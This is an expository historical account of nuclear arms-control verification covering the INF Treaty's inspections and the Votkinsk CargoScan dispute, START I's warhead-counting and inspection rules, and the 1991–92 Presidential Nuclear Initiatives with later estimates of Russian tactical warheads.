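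American officials now had to think about what Soviet inspectors would see. One plan under discussion would have let inspectors visit any suspect facility at two hours' notice and stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country. Carlucci said in early August that the intelligence agencies were divided over letting Soviet inspectors into American factories, with some wanting exemptions, and that the idea was raising doubts among allies. On 25 August American negotiators presented a much narrower plan. It sharply cut the number of inspections and no longer stationed inspectors at missile factories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned the same day that the Soviet Union might use verification to acquire American technology unrelated to the treaty.

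The State Department denied that it had softened its position. Its spokeswoman said that verification had become simpler because Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate all the missiles instead of leaving 100 warheads on each side. This argument has some merit, because a single missile proves a violation of a total ban, while under a numerical limit an inspector who finds a missile must also know whether it exceeds the limit. Other officials told reporters that the new plan removed provisions that Moscow could have used for spying.

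The change to a total ban and the narrower plan came only weeks apart, so the timing does not show which reason mattered more. Nitze openly gave the second reason in a speech a week after the signing, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He said that only inspections anytime and anywhere, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of guaranteeing that the Soviet Union had hidden no missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was not in American interests. The transparency–security trade-off had led the United States to limit the inspections. The United States never took up the broader Soviet offer, so nobody found out whether the Soviet Union would have honoured it.

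Nitze argued that the narrower rules were good enough. The Soviet Union might hide a few missiles, but it could not keep a militarily significant force without testing the missiles, training crews and maintaining bases, and these activities would be noticed. As in the earlier numerical example, a small chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the gain from it is small. The argument is weaker if a few untested missiles would be valuable in a crisis, but both sides already had thousands of strategic warheads that could hit the same targets.

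The trade-off helps explain why the inspections shrank, but not why the Soviet Union accepted them. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, points to political change in both countries. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in a deal. If upheaval in the rival's politics makes it less sure, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with strong monitoring. When Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel on 10 September 1987, verification topped their list of unresolved issues, and they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials were studying Reagan's troubles in the same period. Yakovlev's memorandum only partly fits this explanation, because he saw a weakened president as a reason to make concessions quickly, not as a sign that the United States had become more trustworthy.

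Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It entered into force on 1 June 1988.

### Five kinds of inspection

The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out its inspections and escort Soviet teams. The agency's first director, General Roland Lajoie, stressed that his teams could visit only the sites the Soviet Union had declared, and could look only for the missiles and equipment the treaty covered. It was not an "anyplace, anytime" regime (Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*). The agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives the following counts as of June 1994.

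| Type | Purpose | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | check the declared numbers and locations | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | watch or confirm destruction | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | confirm that a site had ended all banned activity | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | revisit a current or former site | 105 | 105 |
| Portal monitoring | check what left a former missile plant | 290 | 279 |
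| Total | | 749 | 554 |

Portal monitoring took place at only one plant in each country, so those entries do not represent separate sites. The United States carried out more baseline, elimination and close-out inspections largely because the Soviet missiles were spread over far more sites.

Baseline inspections checked the data the two sides had exchanged on their missiles, launchers and bases. Between 1 July and 29 August 1988, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to the agency's official history. (The slightly higher American figure in the table comes from the agency's later count.) Soviet officials at first refused to take an SS-20 out of its canister, saying that the missile became unstable outside it. They later relented, and American inspectors measured and weighed both stages with their own instruments. Such measurements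 became the standard for later inspections.

The baseline results broadly confirmed the declarations, but inspectors who visited only declared sites could not rule out missiles hidden elsewhere.

Inspectors made a close-out inspection after a country had removed the missiles from a base and dismantled the structures built for them. The country could then use the base for something else. The Soviet Union turned several SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American inspectors checked on later short-notice visits that no SS-20s had come back. They could check this partly with radiation detectors, because the SS-20's three warheads gave a different reading from the SS-25's single warhead.

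For a short-notice inspection, a team announced its arrival at least 16 hours ahead but did not name the site until it had landed. The host then had one hour to stop all missiles and launchers from leaving the site and nine hours to bring the team there. Inspectors could search any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. Only the escorts could take photographs, which they did at the inspectors' request. Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for five more. By June 1994, each had made all 105 visits allowed up to then.

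### How a missile was destroyed

A country eliminating missiles gave at least 30 days' notice and brought them to one of a few agreed sites. Inspectors checked that each missile was the declared type. At Kapustin Yar, a Soviet test range, crews opened both ends of an SS-20's canister so that American inspectors could take measurements.

The method of destruction depended on the missile. American crews bolted Pershing rocket motors to a stand, burned off the solid fuel and crushed the empty casings. They drained the cruise missiles of fuel and sawed them in half. Soviet crews blew up most of their SS-20s, but in 1988 they launched 72 without warheads, which the treaty allowed for the first six months. The inspectors watched and then reported the results in English and Russian. They certified that crews had followed the required procedure, but they had no authority to decide whether a country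 was complying with the treaty. Richter explains that the governments reserved that judgement for themselves.

The schedule kept the unequal cuts from giving either side an advantage along the way by holding both to the same ceiling, rather than requiring them to destroy equal numbers each month. By 1 November 1990, neither could keep intermediate-range launchers deployed for more than 171 warheads, which for the Soviet Union meant 57 SS-20s. The Soviet Union had more missiles to destroy, so it worked faster, eliminating 1,022 in the first year. The United States eliminated its last Pershing II on 6 May 1991, and the Soviet Union eliminated its last SS-20 on 12 May. By then American teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet teams more than 230.

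### The Votkinsk problem

The factory in Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, had assembled SS-20s and still assembled SS-25s, which the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar railcars, in canisters of similar size and weight. Soviet negotiators called them "outwardly similar, but not interchangeable", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. American officials feared the plant might ship SS-20s in SS-25 canisters.

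This brought back the factory monitoring that the United States had dropped in August. Its spokeswoman said at the time that a ban would make the monitoring unnecessary because the factory would have to be dismantled. But three weeks earlier, Carlucci had said that the two missiles seemed to come from the same plant. The official reason for dropping the monitoring was therefore weak from the start, which makes it more likely that fear of Soviet spying played a large part.

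Under the final rules, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the Votkinsk plant and watched it around the clock. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. Anything large enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage had to leave through a single gate, the portal, which had one railway line and one road. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm when a vehicle left, and an infrared device recorded its shape. Inspectors then entered each missile railcar and measured the canister.

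The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long, respectively, so to tell the missiles apart, inspectors had to measure a difference of 20 centimetres inside a sealed canister. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened, though even then they had trouble seeing past the third stage. These random checks were good at deterring large-scale cheating but could easily miss a single missile. Suppose, hypothetically, that the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and one was a disguised SS-20. Eight checks would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. If ten were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67 percent.

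The United States wanted to check every missile, so it built an X-ray machine called CargoScan. A cable pulled the railcar carrying the missile through a building, where the machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. These measurements were enough to identify an SS-20, so the Americans did not need an image of the whole missile. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum that set out how the machine would work.

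The treaty gave the Soviet Union a matching right, although no American factory was making a missile that resembled a banned one. The Soviets chose to monitor a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The plant became the only American defence plant placed under continuous Soviet inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The surrounding complex still made other rocket motors, so the Americans put a double fence around the area that had worked on the Pershing. Soviet inspectors weighed and measured vehicles leaving that area but did not use an X-ray machine.

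### The dispute over CargoScan

By early 1990 American experts considered CargoScan ready, but Soviet officials disagreed. They raised questions about the storage of its magnetic tapes, X-ray safety and joint operating procedures. They also wanted to be sure that the machine would not photograph more of the missile than was needed to measure it, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported.

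On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The American commander asked for a scan and the Soviet side refused. The two sides put the railcar in a nearby building and watched it together while their governments negotiated. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that factory officials said the fines for late delivery had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would contribute. On 9 March the Soviet side announced that the missile would leave without a scan. The Americans protested and used their right to have the canister opened. They looked inside with flashlights and saw three stages, which indicated an SS-25. Two more missiles left unscanned after inspectors measured their railcars by hand.

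Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and a delegation from each capital spent five days at Votkinsk. They changed technical and operating procedures to meet the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could measure, and the machine was in regular use by the end of March. The United States classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation. The older inspection method helped contain the dispute because it gave the Americans some evidence about the missile while the argument over the X-ray continued.

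In the same month, it also emerged that East Germany had 24 SS-23 missiles. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, so they were no longer Soviet and it had no duty to declare or destroy them. The discovery exposed a gap in the treaty, which bound only the United States and the Soviet Union and gave American inspectors no right to search for weapons that belonged to East Germany.

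### The end of the treaty

The treaty banned the missiles indefinitely, but its inspections ended on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after it entered into force. From then on, each side had to rely on national technical means, though the two governments could still discuss complaints in a joint commission.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile beyond the 500-kilometre limit. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. According to Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, Russia had tested it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and to shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some long-range tests from fixed launchers of missiles not meant for use on land, so the violation became clear only when analysts connected the two sets of tests. Russia denied the charge and put the missile's maximum range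 at 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister in Moscow, but the display could not prove the missile's range, and American officials did not attend.

Russia in turn accused the United States of breaking the treaty. It said that the launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles, and that American armed drones and some of the target missiles used in defence tests were violations too. The United States rejected all these charges. Richter points out that by this time the two countries had no jointly gathered data to settle these disputes, and they could not agree on a new inspection system. The old inspections might not have settled them anyway, since the short-notice visits covered only sites connected with the missiles of the 1980s.

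The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, and the treaty ended. Russia then promised not to deploy ground-launched missiles of these ranges in any region where the United States had not done so first. American officials gave the promise little weight because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the promise, citing American moves to place intermediate-range missiles in Europe and Asia.

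## START I: counting and inspecting the long-range forces

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 "accountable" warheads each, on no more than 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991, nine years after Reagan proposed it. Unlike the INF Treaty, START I left each side with a large legal force, so inspectors had to count the missiles and the warheads on them. The treaty's counting rules deliberately left out thousands of bomber weapons, which is one reason accounts of its effect differ so widely.

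### The limits and who wanted them

According to *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification* (Thomson, 1992), Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed a 50 percent cut in strategic weapons at Geneva in 1985 and agreed on the two main ceilings at Reykjavik a year later. In 1987 they added sublimits on ballistic missile warheads and heavy missiles. The table compares the final limits with the forces each side declared as of September 1990. The declared figures come from the US government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online.

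| | Limit for each side | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Accountable warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Heavy ICBMs (and their warheads) | 154 (1,540) | none | 308 (3,080) |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | within limit | within limit |
| Throw-weight, in tonnes | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

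The United States demanded the sublimit on heavy missiles, which applied only to the ten-warhead SS-18. Woolf explains that the aim was to make a sudden first strike less tempting in a crisis. One SS-18 could attack several silos, and it was itself a valuable target that Soviet leaders might want to launch before they lost it. In 1990 the Soviet Union had about three SS-18 warheads for every American ICBM. The sublimit would halve the SS-18 force, but the United States planned to keep only 550 of its 1,000 ICBMs, so the ratio would still be about 2.8 to one. The Soviet Union had to meet the limit by eliminating launchers, at least 22 a year, and the treaty did not let it meet the limit by taking warheads off its SS-18s.

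Throw-weight is the weight a missile can lift toward its target, including its warheads and the mechanism that releases them. Soviet missiles could lift almost three times as much as American ones, and American planners feared that the Soviet Union could use the spare capacity to quickly exceed the treaty's warhead limits. The treaty's throw-weight ceiling required a 46 percent cut from the Soviet Union and none from the United States. The sublimit of 4,900 ballistic missile warheads also favored the United States, which had 574 heavy bombers to the Soviet Union's 162. The sublimit pushed both sides toward bombers, which are poor weapons for a surprise attack because they take hours to reach their targets.

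Mobile missiles are likely to survive a first strike because they are hard to find, but this also makes them hard for inspectors to count. The Soviet Union had already deployed mobile ICBMs on trucks and trains, and the United States was developing its own. START I allowed each side up to 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs, more than either had on such missiles, and restricted where the launchers could go.

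Soviet negotiators wanted limits on American aircraft in Europe and on aircraft carriers, but the United States refused. They got a cap on the number of long-range cruise missiles each bomber could carry, and a promise that American missile submarines would leave their base at Holy Loch in Scotland. Both militaries also gave up less than the treaty's numbers suggest. *Making A Virtue of Necessity* (Norris and Cochran, 1990) examined the weapons due for retirement and found that most were old and would have left service anyway.

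### What counted as a warhead

Under START I, the two governments agreed on how many warheads each type of missile would count as carrying, then multiplied that number by the number of deployed launchers for that type. A silo or submarine tube counted as loaded even when it was empty, so neither side could lower its total by temporarily removing missiles.

For a new type of missile, the number of warheads counted was the most re-entry vehicles it had carried in a flight test. A government could have cheated by testing a large missile with only one or two, so the negotiators set a minimum: 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. In the official commentary's example, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and re-entry vehicles of 100 kilograms gives 4.4, so it counts as at least four. Modern missiles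 use about half their throw-weight for re-entry vehicles, but the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its designs were less efficient.

Either side could also claim credit for removing up to 1,250 warheads from existing missiles. Because crews could later put the warheads back, a country that removed more than two from a missile had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one.

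The rules for bombers were much looser. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20. A Soviet one counted as eight and could carry up to 16. Every other nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs and short-range missiles it carried. Mehuron's *Reductions in the US Strategic Nuclear Arsenal* lists the force the United States expected to have under the treaty. Applying the counting rules to that force gives the last column below.

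| Planned US force | Weapons at full load | Treaty count |
|---|---|---|
| 550 ICBMs | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 18 Trident submarines | 3,456 | 3,456 |
| 93 B-52H bombers with cruise missiles | 1,860 | 930 |
| 95 B-1B bombers | 1,520 | 95 |
| 20 B-2 bombers | 320 | 20 |
| Total | 8,556 | 5,901 |

The treaty's counting rules left out 2,655 weapons, more than half of them on the B-1B. Another 28 B-1Bs would have raised the actual total to 9,004 but the treaty count to only 5,929. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (1996) says the United States could have had 9,000 weapons in this way under a ceiling of 6,000, though the treaty did not cap the actual total at 9,000.

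Negotiators justified the discount mainly on the grounds that bomber weapons, which are normally kept in storage, were hard to verify. Norris and Cochran considered this an excuse for protecting military programmes. The Washington Post reported in April 1990 that the undercounting would leave room for 1,633 new short-range attack missiles and at least 1,200 advanced cruise missiles. Norris and Cochran's view gained support in June 1992, less than a year after the signing, when Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed that their next treaty would count the weapons each bomber was equipped to carry. But the discount also had a strategic rationale, since both governments had reason to prefer slow bombers to fast missiles.

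The Soviet Union accepted the cruise missile rule after winning a restriction on it. The discount covered only the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind, and any others counted at their full load. These bombers could carry 1,500 uncounted American missiles and 1,440 Soviet ones, so the allowances were nearly equal on paper. In practice the United States gained more, because the Soviet Union had fewer than 180 heavy bombers of all kinds.

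### Data, satellites and missile tests

Verification began with a data exchange. Each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons and sent a complete update every six months, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes. A government could lie, but because it had declared a specific number of missiles at each base, any extra missile the other side found there was evidence of a violation.

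Between updates, the two governments sent each other notifications, of which Thomson counts 82 types, covering movements, missile tests, eliminations and new bases. These made it harder for a country to hide surplus missiles by moving them from site to site ahead of the inspectors. A satellite photograph of a missile on the road could expose cheating if the country had not announced the move. Limits on relocation also helped. A mobile launcher moving to a new base had to arrive within 25 days, and no more than 15 percent of road-mobile launchers (or five, if that was more) could be relocating at once.

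Satellites could miss launchers parked under a roof. The treaty therefore confined road-mobile missiles to base areas of up to five square kilometres, with no more than ten launchers in each. The missiles could leave only for training, maintenance or other permitted movements. Seven times a year, each side could pick one of the other's bases and ask for the mobile launchers or bombers there to be displayed. The host had 12 hours to open the shelter roofs and move the launchers at least halfway out, and had to keep them in view until 18 hours after the request. The short notice left little time to drive surplus launchers away.

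During a test flight, a missile transmits telemetry, measurements that its designers use to assess its performance. START I required each side to broadcast this data without encryption and to hand over recordings afterwards, along with the missile's acceleration and the times at which its stages and re-entry vehicles separated. Analysts could use the recordings to estimate throw-weight and to count how many times the missile performed the procedure for releasing a warhead. Each procedure counted as a warhead even if nothing was released, so a country could not secretly practice releasing extra warheads by leaving slots empty.

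The rules on telemetry also balanced transparency against security. Each side could withhold some data from up to 11 test flights a year, but only data from the missile's front section, which includes the re-entry vehicles. This protected some secrets of warhead design without hiding how many warheads the missile could release.

### Inspections and eliminations

The treaty created twelve types of on-site inspection, three of them tied to exhibitions of equipment. The table below groups them by the kind of cheating they were meant to catch.

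| Inspection | How often | Form of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | in the first months | false initial declarations |
| Data update | 15 a year | undeclared changes at known bases |
| New facility | after a new site was declared | false figures for that site |
| Re-entry vehicle | 10 a year | more warheads on a missile than its agreed number |
| Suspect site | within the quota of 15 | secret assembly of mobile missiles at listed plants |
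| Post-exercise | up to 40 percent of the bases involved | extra mobile missiles brought in during an exercise |
| Conversion or elimination | when weapons were converted or destroyed | faked destruction |
| Close-out | when a site closed | incomplete closure |
| Formerly declared site | 3 a year | secret reuse of closed sites |
| Exhibitions (three types) | mainly for new types and variants | equipment that differed from its declared design |

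A typical data update inspection involved ten inspectors, who had 24 hours at the site and could extend the visit by eight hours. Re-entry vehicle inspections let inspectors count the warheads on a missile, which satellites could not do. With ten of these inspections a year, only a small violation was likely to escape notice, as with the random checks at Votkinsk. Suppose a country had 1,000 missiles, 100 of them carried an extra warhead, and each inspection covered one missile chosen at random. Inspectors would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation within a year. If 500 missiles carried an extra warhead, the chance would be 99.9 percent.

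Inspectors also watched the gates of factories that made mobile missiles, at Votkinsk in Russia, Pavlograd in Ukraine and Promontory in Utah. They counted the missiles that came out, each of which had its own serial number. Neither side could keep more than 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers, because crews could have used a hidden stock of spares to reload after a first salvo.

Despite their name, "suspect-site" inspections initially covered only three specified plants in each country. To find a secret factory anywhere else, a government had to rely on its own intelligence.

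The elimination rules were strictest for launchers and bombers. At an air base in Arizona, a crane dropped a 5,900-kilogram steel blade on retired B-52s, cutting each one into five pieces. Crews left the wreckage in the open for three months so that satellites could confirm the result. Silos were demolished where they stood. According to FAS's chronology *START-1*, the United States demolished 150 of them at one base in Missouri between December 1993 and December 1997. The treaty did not require the missiles from those silos to be destroyed, because it did not limit how many spare silo-based or submarine-launched missiles a country could keep. A stored missile was of little immediate use without a launcher, and launchers took a long time to build.

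### A dispute over space rockets

Either side could call a meeting of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission to discuss a suspected violation or to change technical procedures. The commission made decisions by agreement and could not impose a ruling.

One dispute began in 1994, when John Holum, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that Russia had converted an SS-19 missile into a space rocket without properly notifying the other parties. Russia had reportedly used SS-25s in the same way. It argued that some reporting rules did not apply to missiles rebuilt for space launches. American officials objected that they could lose track of how many ICBMs Russia had and where it kept them.

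The treaty text, as copied by FAS, strongly supports the American position. If a country had tested or deployed a missile as a weapon, all missiles of that type counted as weapons. The treaty also limited the number of missiles and launchers at space launch sites, which would have made little sense if converted missiles had been exempt. The two governments settled the dispute in 1995, and the commission issued a joint statement on the space-launch provisions. Russia could continue to launch satellites on old missiles, which gave it a use for weapons it no longer needed.

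### The results in 2001

The treaty took effect on 5 December 1994, after Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to take on the Soviet Union's obligations. By mid-1996 both sides were already below the interim ceilings set for December 1997. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that Russia had kept eliminating weapons through a bitter election and Yeltsin's illness. The final deadline was 5 December 2001. The figures below for 1994 and 2001 are from the State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001).

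| Treaty count | 1990 | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 1,838 | 1,238 |
| US warheads | 10,563 | 8,824 | 5,949 |
| Soviet or successor states' delivery vehicles | 2,500 | 1,956 | 1,140 |
| Soviet or successor states' warheads | 10,271 | 9,568 | 5,520 |

The last two figures for 2001 were American projections, but they were very close to the 1,136 delivery vehicles and 5,518 warheads that Russia declared in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Russia added that it still had questions about how other obligations were being met. More than a third of the American warhead reduction came before the treaty took effect.

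Under START I, the two sides' declared accountable warheads fell by 45 percent, from 20,834 in 1990 to about 11,470 in 2001. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *5 December 1994* is one of the pages that repeat a popular claim that the treaty removed about 80 percent of all strategic nuclear weapons then in existence. That cannot be right, because an 80 percent cut would have left about 4,200 warheads, and the treaty allowed the two sides a combined 12,000.

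The number of real weapons probably fell by less, because the treaty count left out many bomber weapons. Before the treaty was finished, Norris and Cochran predicted a fall from 23,300 to 16,000, or 31 percent. Mehuron's figures for the United States alone show a planned fall from 12,646 to 8,556, or 32 percent. Both forecasts assume particular bomber forces, so the actual number of weapons in service in 2001 may have been different. Still, "about a third" describes what the treaty required much better than "80 percent" does.

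START I did not require the two sides to destroy even this third, since it covered deployed weapons and let them store the warheads they removed. *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* cites estimates that in 2001 the United States held more than 5,000 strategic and tactical warheads in reserve and Russia had stockpiled more than 13,000.

The limits and inspections stayed in force for another eight years. The two governments could have extended the treaty five years at a time but chose to negotiate a replacement. START I expired on 5 December 2009, before the new treaty was ready. Both sides said they would keep observing the old treaty's terms in the meantime, but neither had the right to inspect the other's strategic forces until the replacement took effect in February 2011.

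## The 1991–92 presidential initiatives: matching cuts without a treaty

START I limited only long-range weapons, not the nuclear artillery shells, mines, torpedoes and short-range missiles that both armed forces still held by the thousand. On 27 September 1991, eight weeks after signing the treaty, Bush announced on television that the United States would give up most of its own weapons of this kind, whatever the Soviet Union did. Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later, and both governments added to them in January 1992. These announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, involved no signed agreement and no inspectors. According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, they took perhaps 17,000 non-strategic weapons out of service, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals up to that time.

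### The exchange

Bush ordered the military to destroy all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including the artillery shells and missile warheads deployed abroad. The navy would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships, attack submarines and land-based aircraft, then destroy many of them and store the rest. The air force kept its tactical bombs. Bush also took all strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles due to be eliminated under START I. He cancelled several new weapons as well.

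One large proposal did depend on Soviet agreement. Bush wanted both sides to eliminate all their land-based missiles with MIRVs. American officials said privately that this would also help remove nuclear weapons from Ukraine and Kazakhstan, since every ICBM in the two republics carried multiple warheads.

Gorbachev matched the cuts in ground-launched and naval weapons and went further in some respects. He promised to withdraw nuclear warheads from anti-aircraft missiles, stop nuclear testing for a year, and reduce accountable strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 that START I allowed. On 28 January 1992 Bush cancelled more strategic programmes. The next day Yeltsin, whose government had inherited the Soviet arsenal a month earlier, confirmed Gorbachev's pledges and announced what share of each category Russia would destroy. The table combines the pledges from both rounds.

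| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched tactical weapons | destroy all | destroy all, including nuclear mines |
| Naval tactical weapons | remove from the fleet, destroy many, store the rest | remove from the fleet, destroy a third, store the rest |
| Air-defence warheads | no pledge | withdraw to central bases, destroy half |
| Air-delivered tactical weapons | keep, except the navy's | destroy half |
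| Strategic bombers | off alert | off alert, weapons in storage |
| ICBMs taken off alert | 450 | 503 |
| Cancelled programmes | mobile ICBMs, a short-range missile for bombers, B-2 bombers beyond the first 20, new warheads for submarine missiles | a small mobile ICBM, a short-range missile for bombers, new rail-based ICBMs, production of existing long-range nuclear cruise missiles |
| Nuclear tests | no pledge | one-year moratorium |

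### Why speed mattered

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) recounts that for a time the American government did not know whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the Soviet General Staff controlled the country's nuclear weapons. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and Ukraine and Russia had already asked for more control over the weapons on their soil. Tactical weapons seemed the easiest to steal, and many were at remote bases. Bush told his aides to prepare a disarmament proposal, and they had one ready in about three weeks, whereas START I had taken nine years from proposal to signature.

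The Soviet military had the same fear and had acted on it first. By early 1991 it had moved its tactical weapons out of every republic except the four that also housed strategic weapons (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan). Corin therefore considers many of the American worries exaggerated in hindsight. But it still made sense to hurry with the tactical weapons still outside Russia. The last of them arrived there in the spring of 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

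Gorbachev probably had reasons besides custody for answering so quickly. According to World History Commons, a teaching archive, the CIA thought that he needed to reassert himself as a leader after the coup and was performing largely for an American audience.

Some American officials had wanted to get rid of these weapons for years. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had argued since the mid-1980s for giving up nuclear cruise missiles on ships. General Colin Powell, the country's senior military officer, had his staff study nuclear artillery. They concluded that the shells were expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete because conventional weapons had become accurate. The army and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney opposed Powell's plan to scrap them. By 1991, however, Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, and the land-based American weapons could no longer reach them.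 Woolf adds that the cuts saved the United States the cost of several modernisation programmes.

This helps explain why neither side insisted on verification. Negotiating inspections would have taken up the time Bush wanted to save, and inspectors would have needed access to warhead storage sites, which were among the most secret places either military had. A government also gains nothing by secretly keeping nuclear artillery it no longer wants, so inspections were less necessary, though only as long as both sides wanted to be rid of the weapons.

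### What the two sides carried out

The United States took its bombers and missiles off alert within days or weeks. It removed its tactical weapons from South Korea by the end of 1991, and by the middle of 1992 it had also removed them from its fleet and, except for some air force bombs, from Europe. Dismantling the warheads took much longer because all of them had to go through the Pantex plant. Some types took much of the decade.

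Gorbachev handed Bush a timetable for the Soviet cuts on 29 October 1991. *Excerpt from the Anatoly S Chernyaev Diary*, written by Gorbachev's adviser, records the text. The Soviet Union would finish destroying the affected naval weapons by 1995, air-defence warheads by 1996, mines by 1998, and artillery shells and missile warheads by 2000. It expected to need eight or nine months to remove the weapons from its fleet, about as long as the Americans. In a paper written that November and excerpted by the Center for History and New Media, the CIA calculated that the pledges would eliminate almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads. It doubted that Gorbachev could carry out the pledges and expected him to ask for American help.

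Withdrawals from the other republics went quickly, but some reports suggest that units inside Russia kept some of their weapons until 1996 or 1997. In 2000, Russia told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it had removed tactical weapons from its surface ships and multi-purpose submarines, and that it would finish the dismantling that year. It never published the figures that would have confirmed these statements.

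Corin cites estimates by Joshua Handler of Princeton University of how much the two tactical arsenals shrank. The American arsenal fell from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, a 77 percent cut. The Soviet arsenal had between 15,000 and 21,700 weapons in 1991, and Russia had 3,590 left in 2001, a cut of 76 to 83 percent. By these estimates, the two countries removed between about 16,900 and 23,600 weapons in total, so the usual figure of 17,000 is at the low end.

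The range is wide mainly because the Soviet Union never said how many tactical weapons it had. Yeltsin made several of his pledges as fractions, and nobody outside Russia could check that it had destroyed half of an unknown number. The speeches also left terms such as "eliminate" undefined. Even some American figures conflict. The United States promised to scrap all its Lance missile warheads, which Handler put at 850, but it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

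The uncertainty about how many tactical weapons existed in 1991 has carried over into later estimates. Russia said in 2018 that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent. A cut of that size from the range for 1991 would leave between 3,750 and 5,425 weapons, almost exactly the 3,700 to 5,400 that Kristensen (2011) gave for Russia in *New Article*. Analysts may have disagreed more about the size of the 1991 stockpile than about how much Russia had cut it.

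### The dispute over Russia's ground forces

Gorbachev and Yeltsin both promised to eliminate all the nuclear warheads of the ground forces. In October 1991, a Soviet deputy foreign minister told American officials that once the Soviet Union carried out the new pledges, it would have no nuclear warheads for any surface-to-surface missile short of intercontinental range, because the INF Treaty had already removed the longer-range missiles in that group.

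Russia later changed course. According to Russian press reports, its Security Council approved a nuclear role for a new short-range missile, the Iskander, in April 1999. The commander of the army's missile troops told reporters in 2003 that his units still trained to use nuclear weapons. In 2005 a Russian general told American officials that he could not say whether Russia would carry out all its pledges. The US government concluded in 2020 that Russia no longer felt bound to give up its ground forces' warheads. It accepted, however, that Russia had moved its tactical weapons to fewer sites and had probably made the stockpile reductions it declared. The Russian foreign ministry says the initiatives are still "relevant" but notes that they are not legally binding.

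The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) divides its highly uncertain total for Russia's non-strategic warheads as follows.

| Russian non-strategic warheads | Estimate, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Naval weapons | 767 |
| Land-based aircraft | 488 |
| Air, missile and coastal defence | 307 |
| Ground-launched missiles | 232 |
| Total | 1,794 |

The first three rows are broadly compatible with the pledges, which allowed Russia to keep part of each category in storage, but the last row is not. It consists of 130 warheads for Iskander missiles and 102 for intermediate-range missiles that the INF Treaty would have banned.

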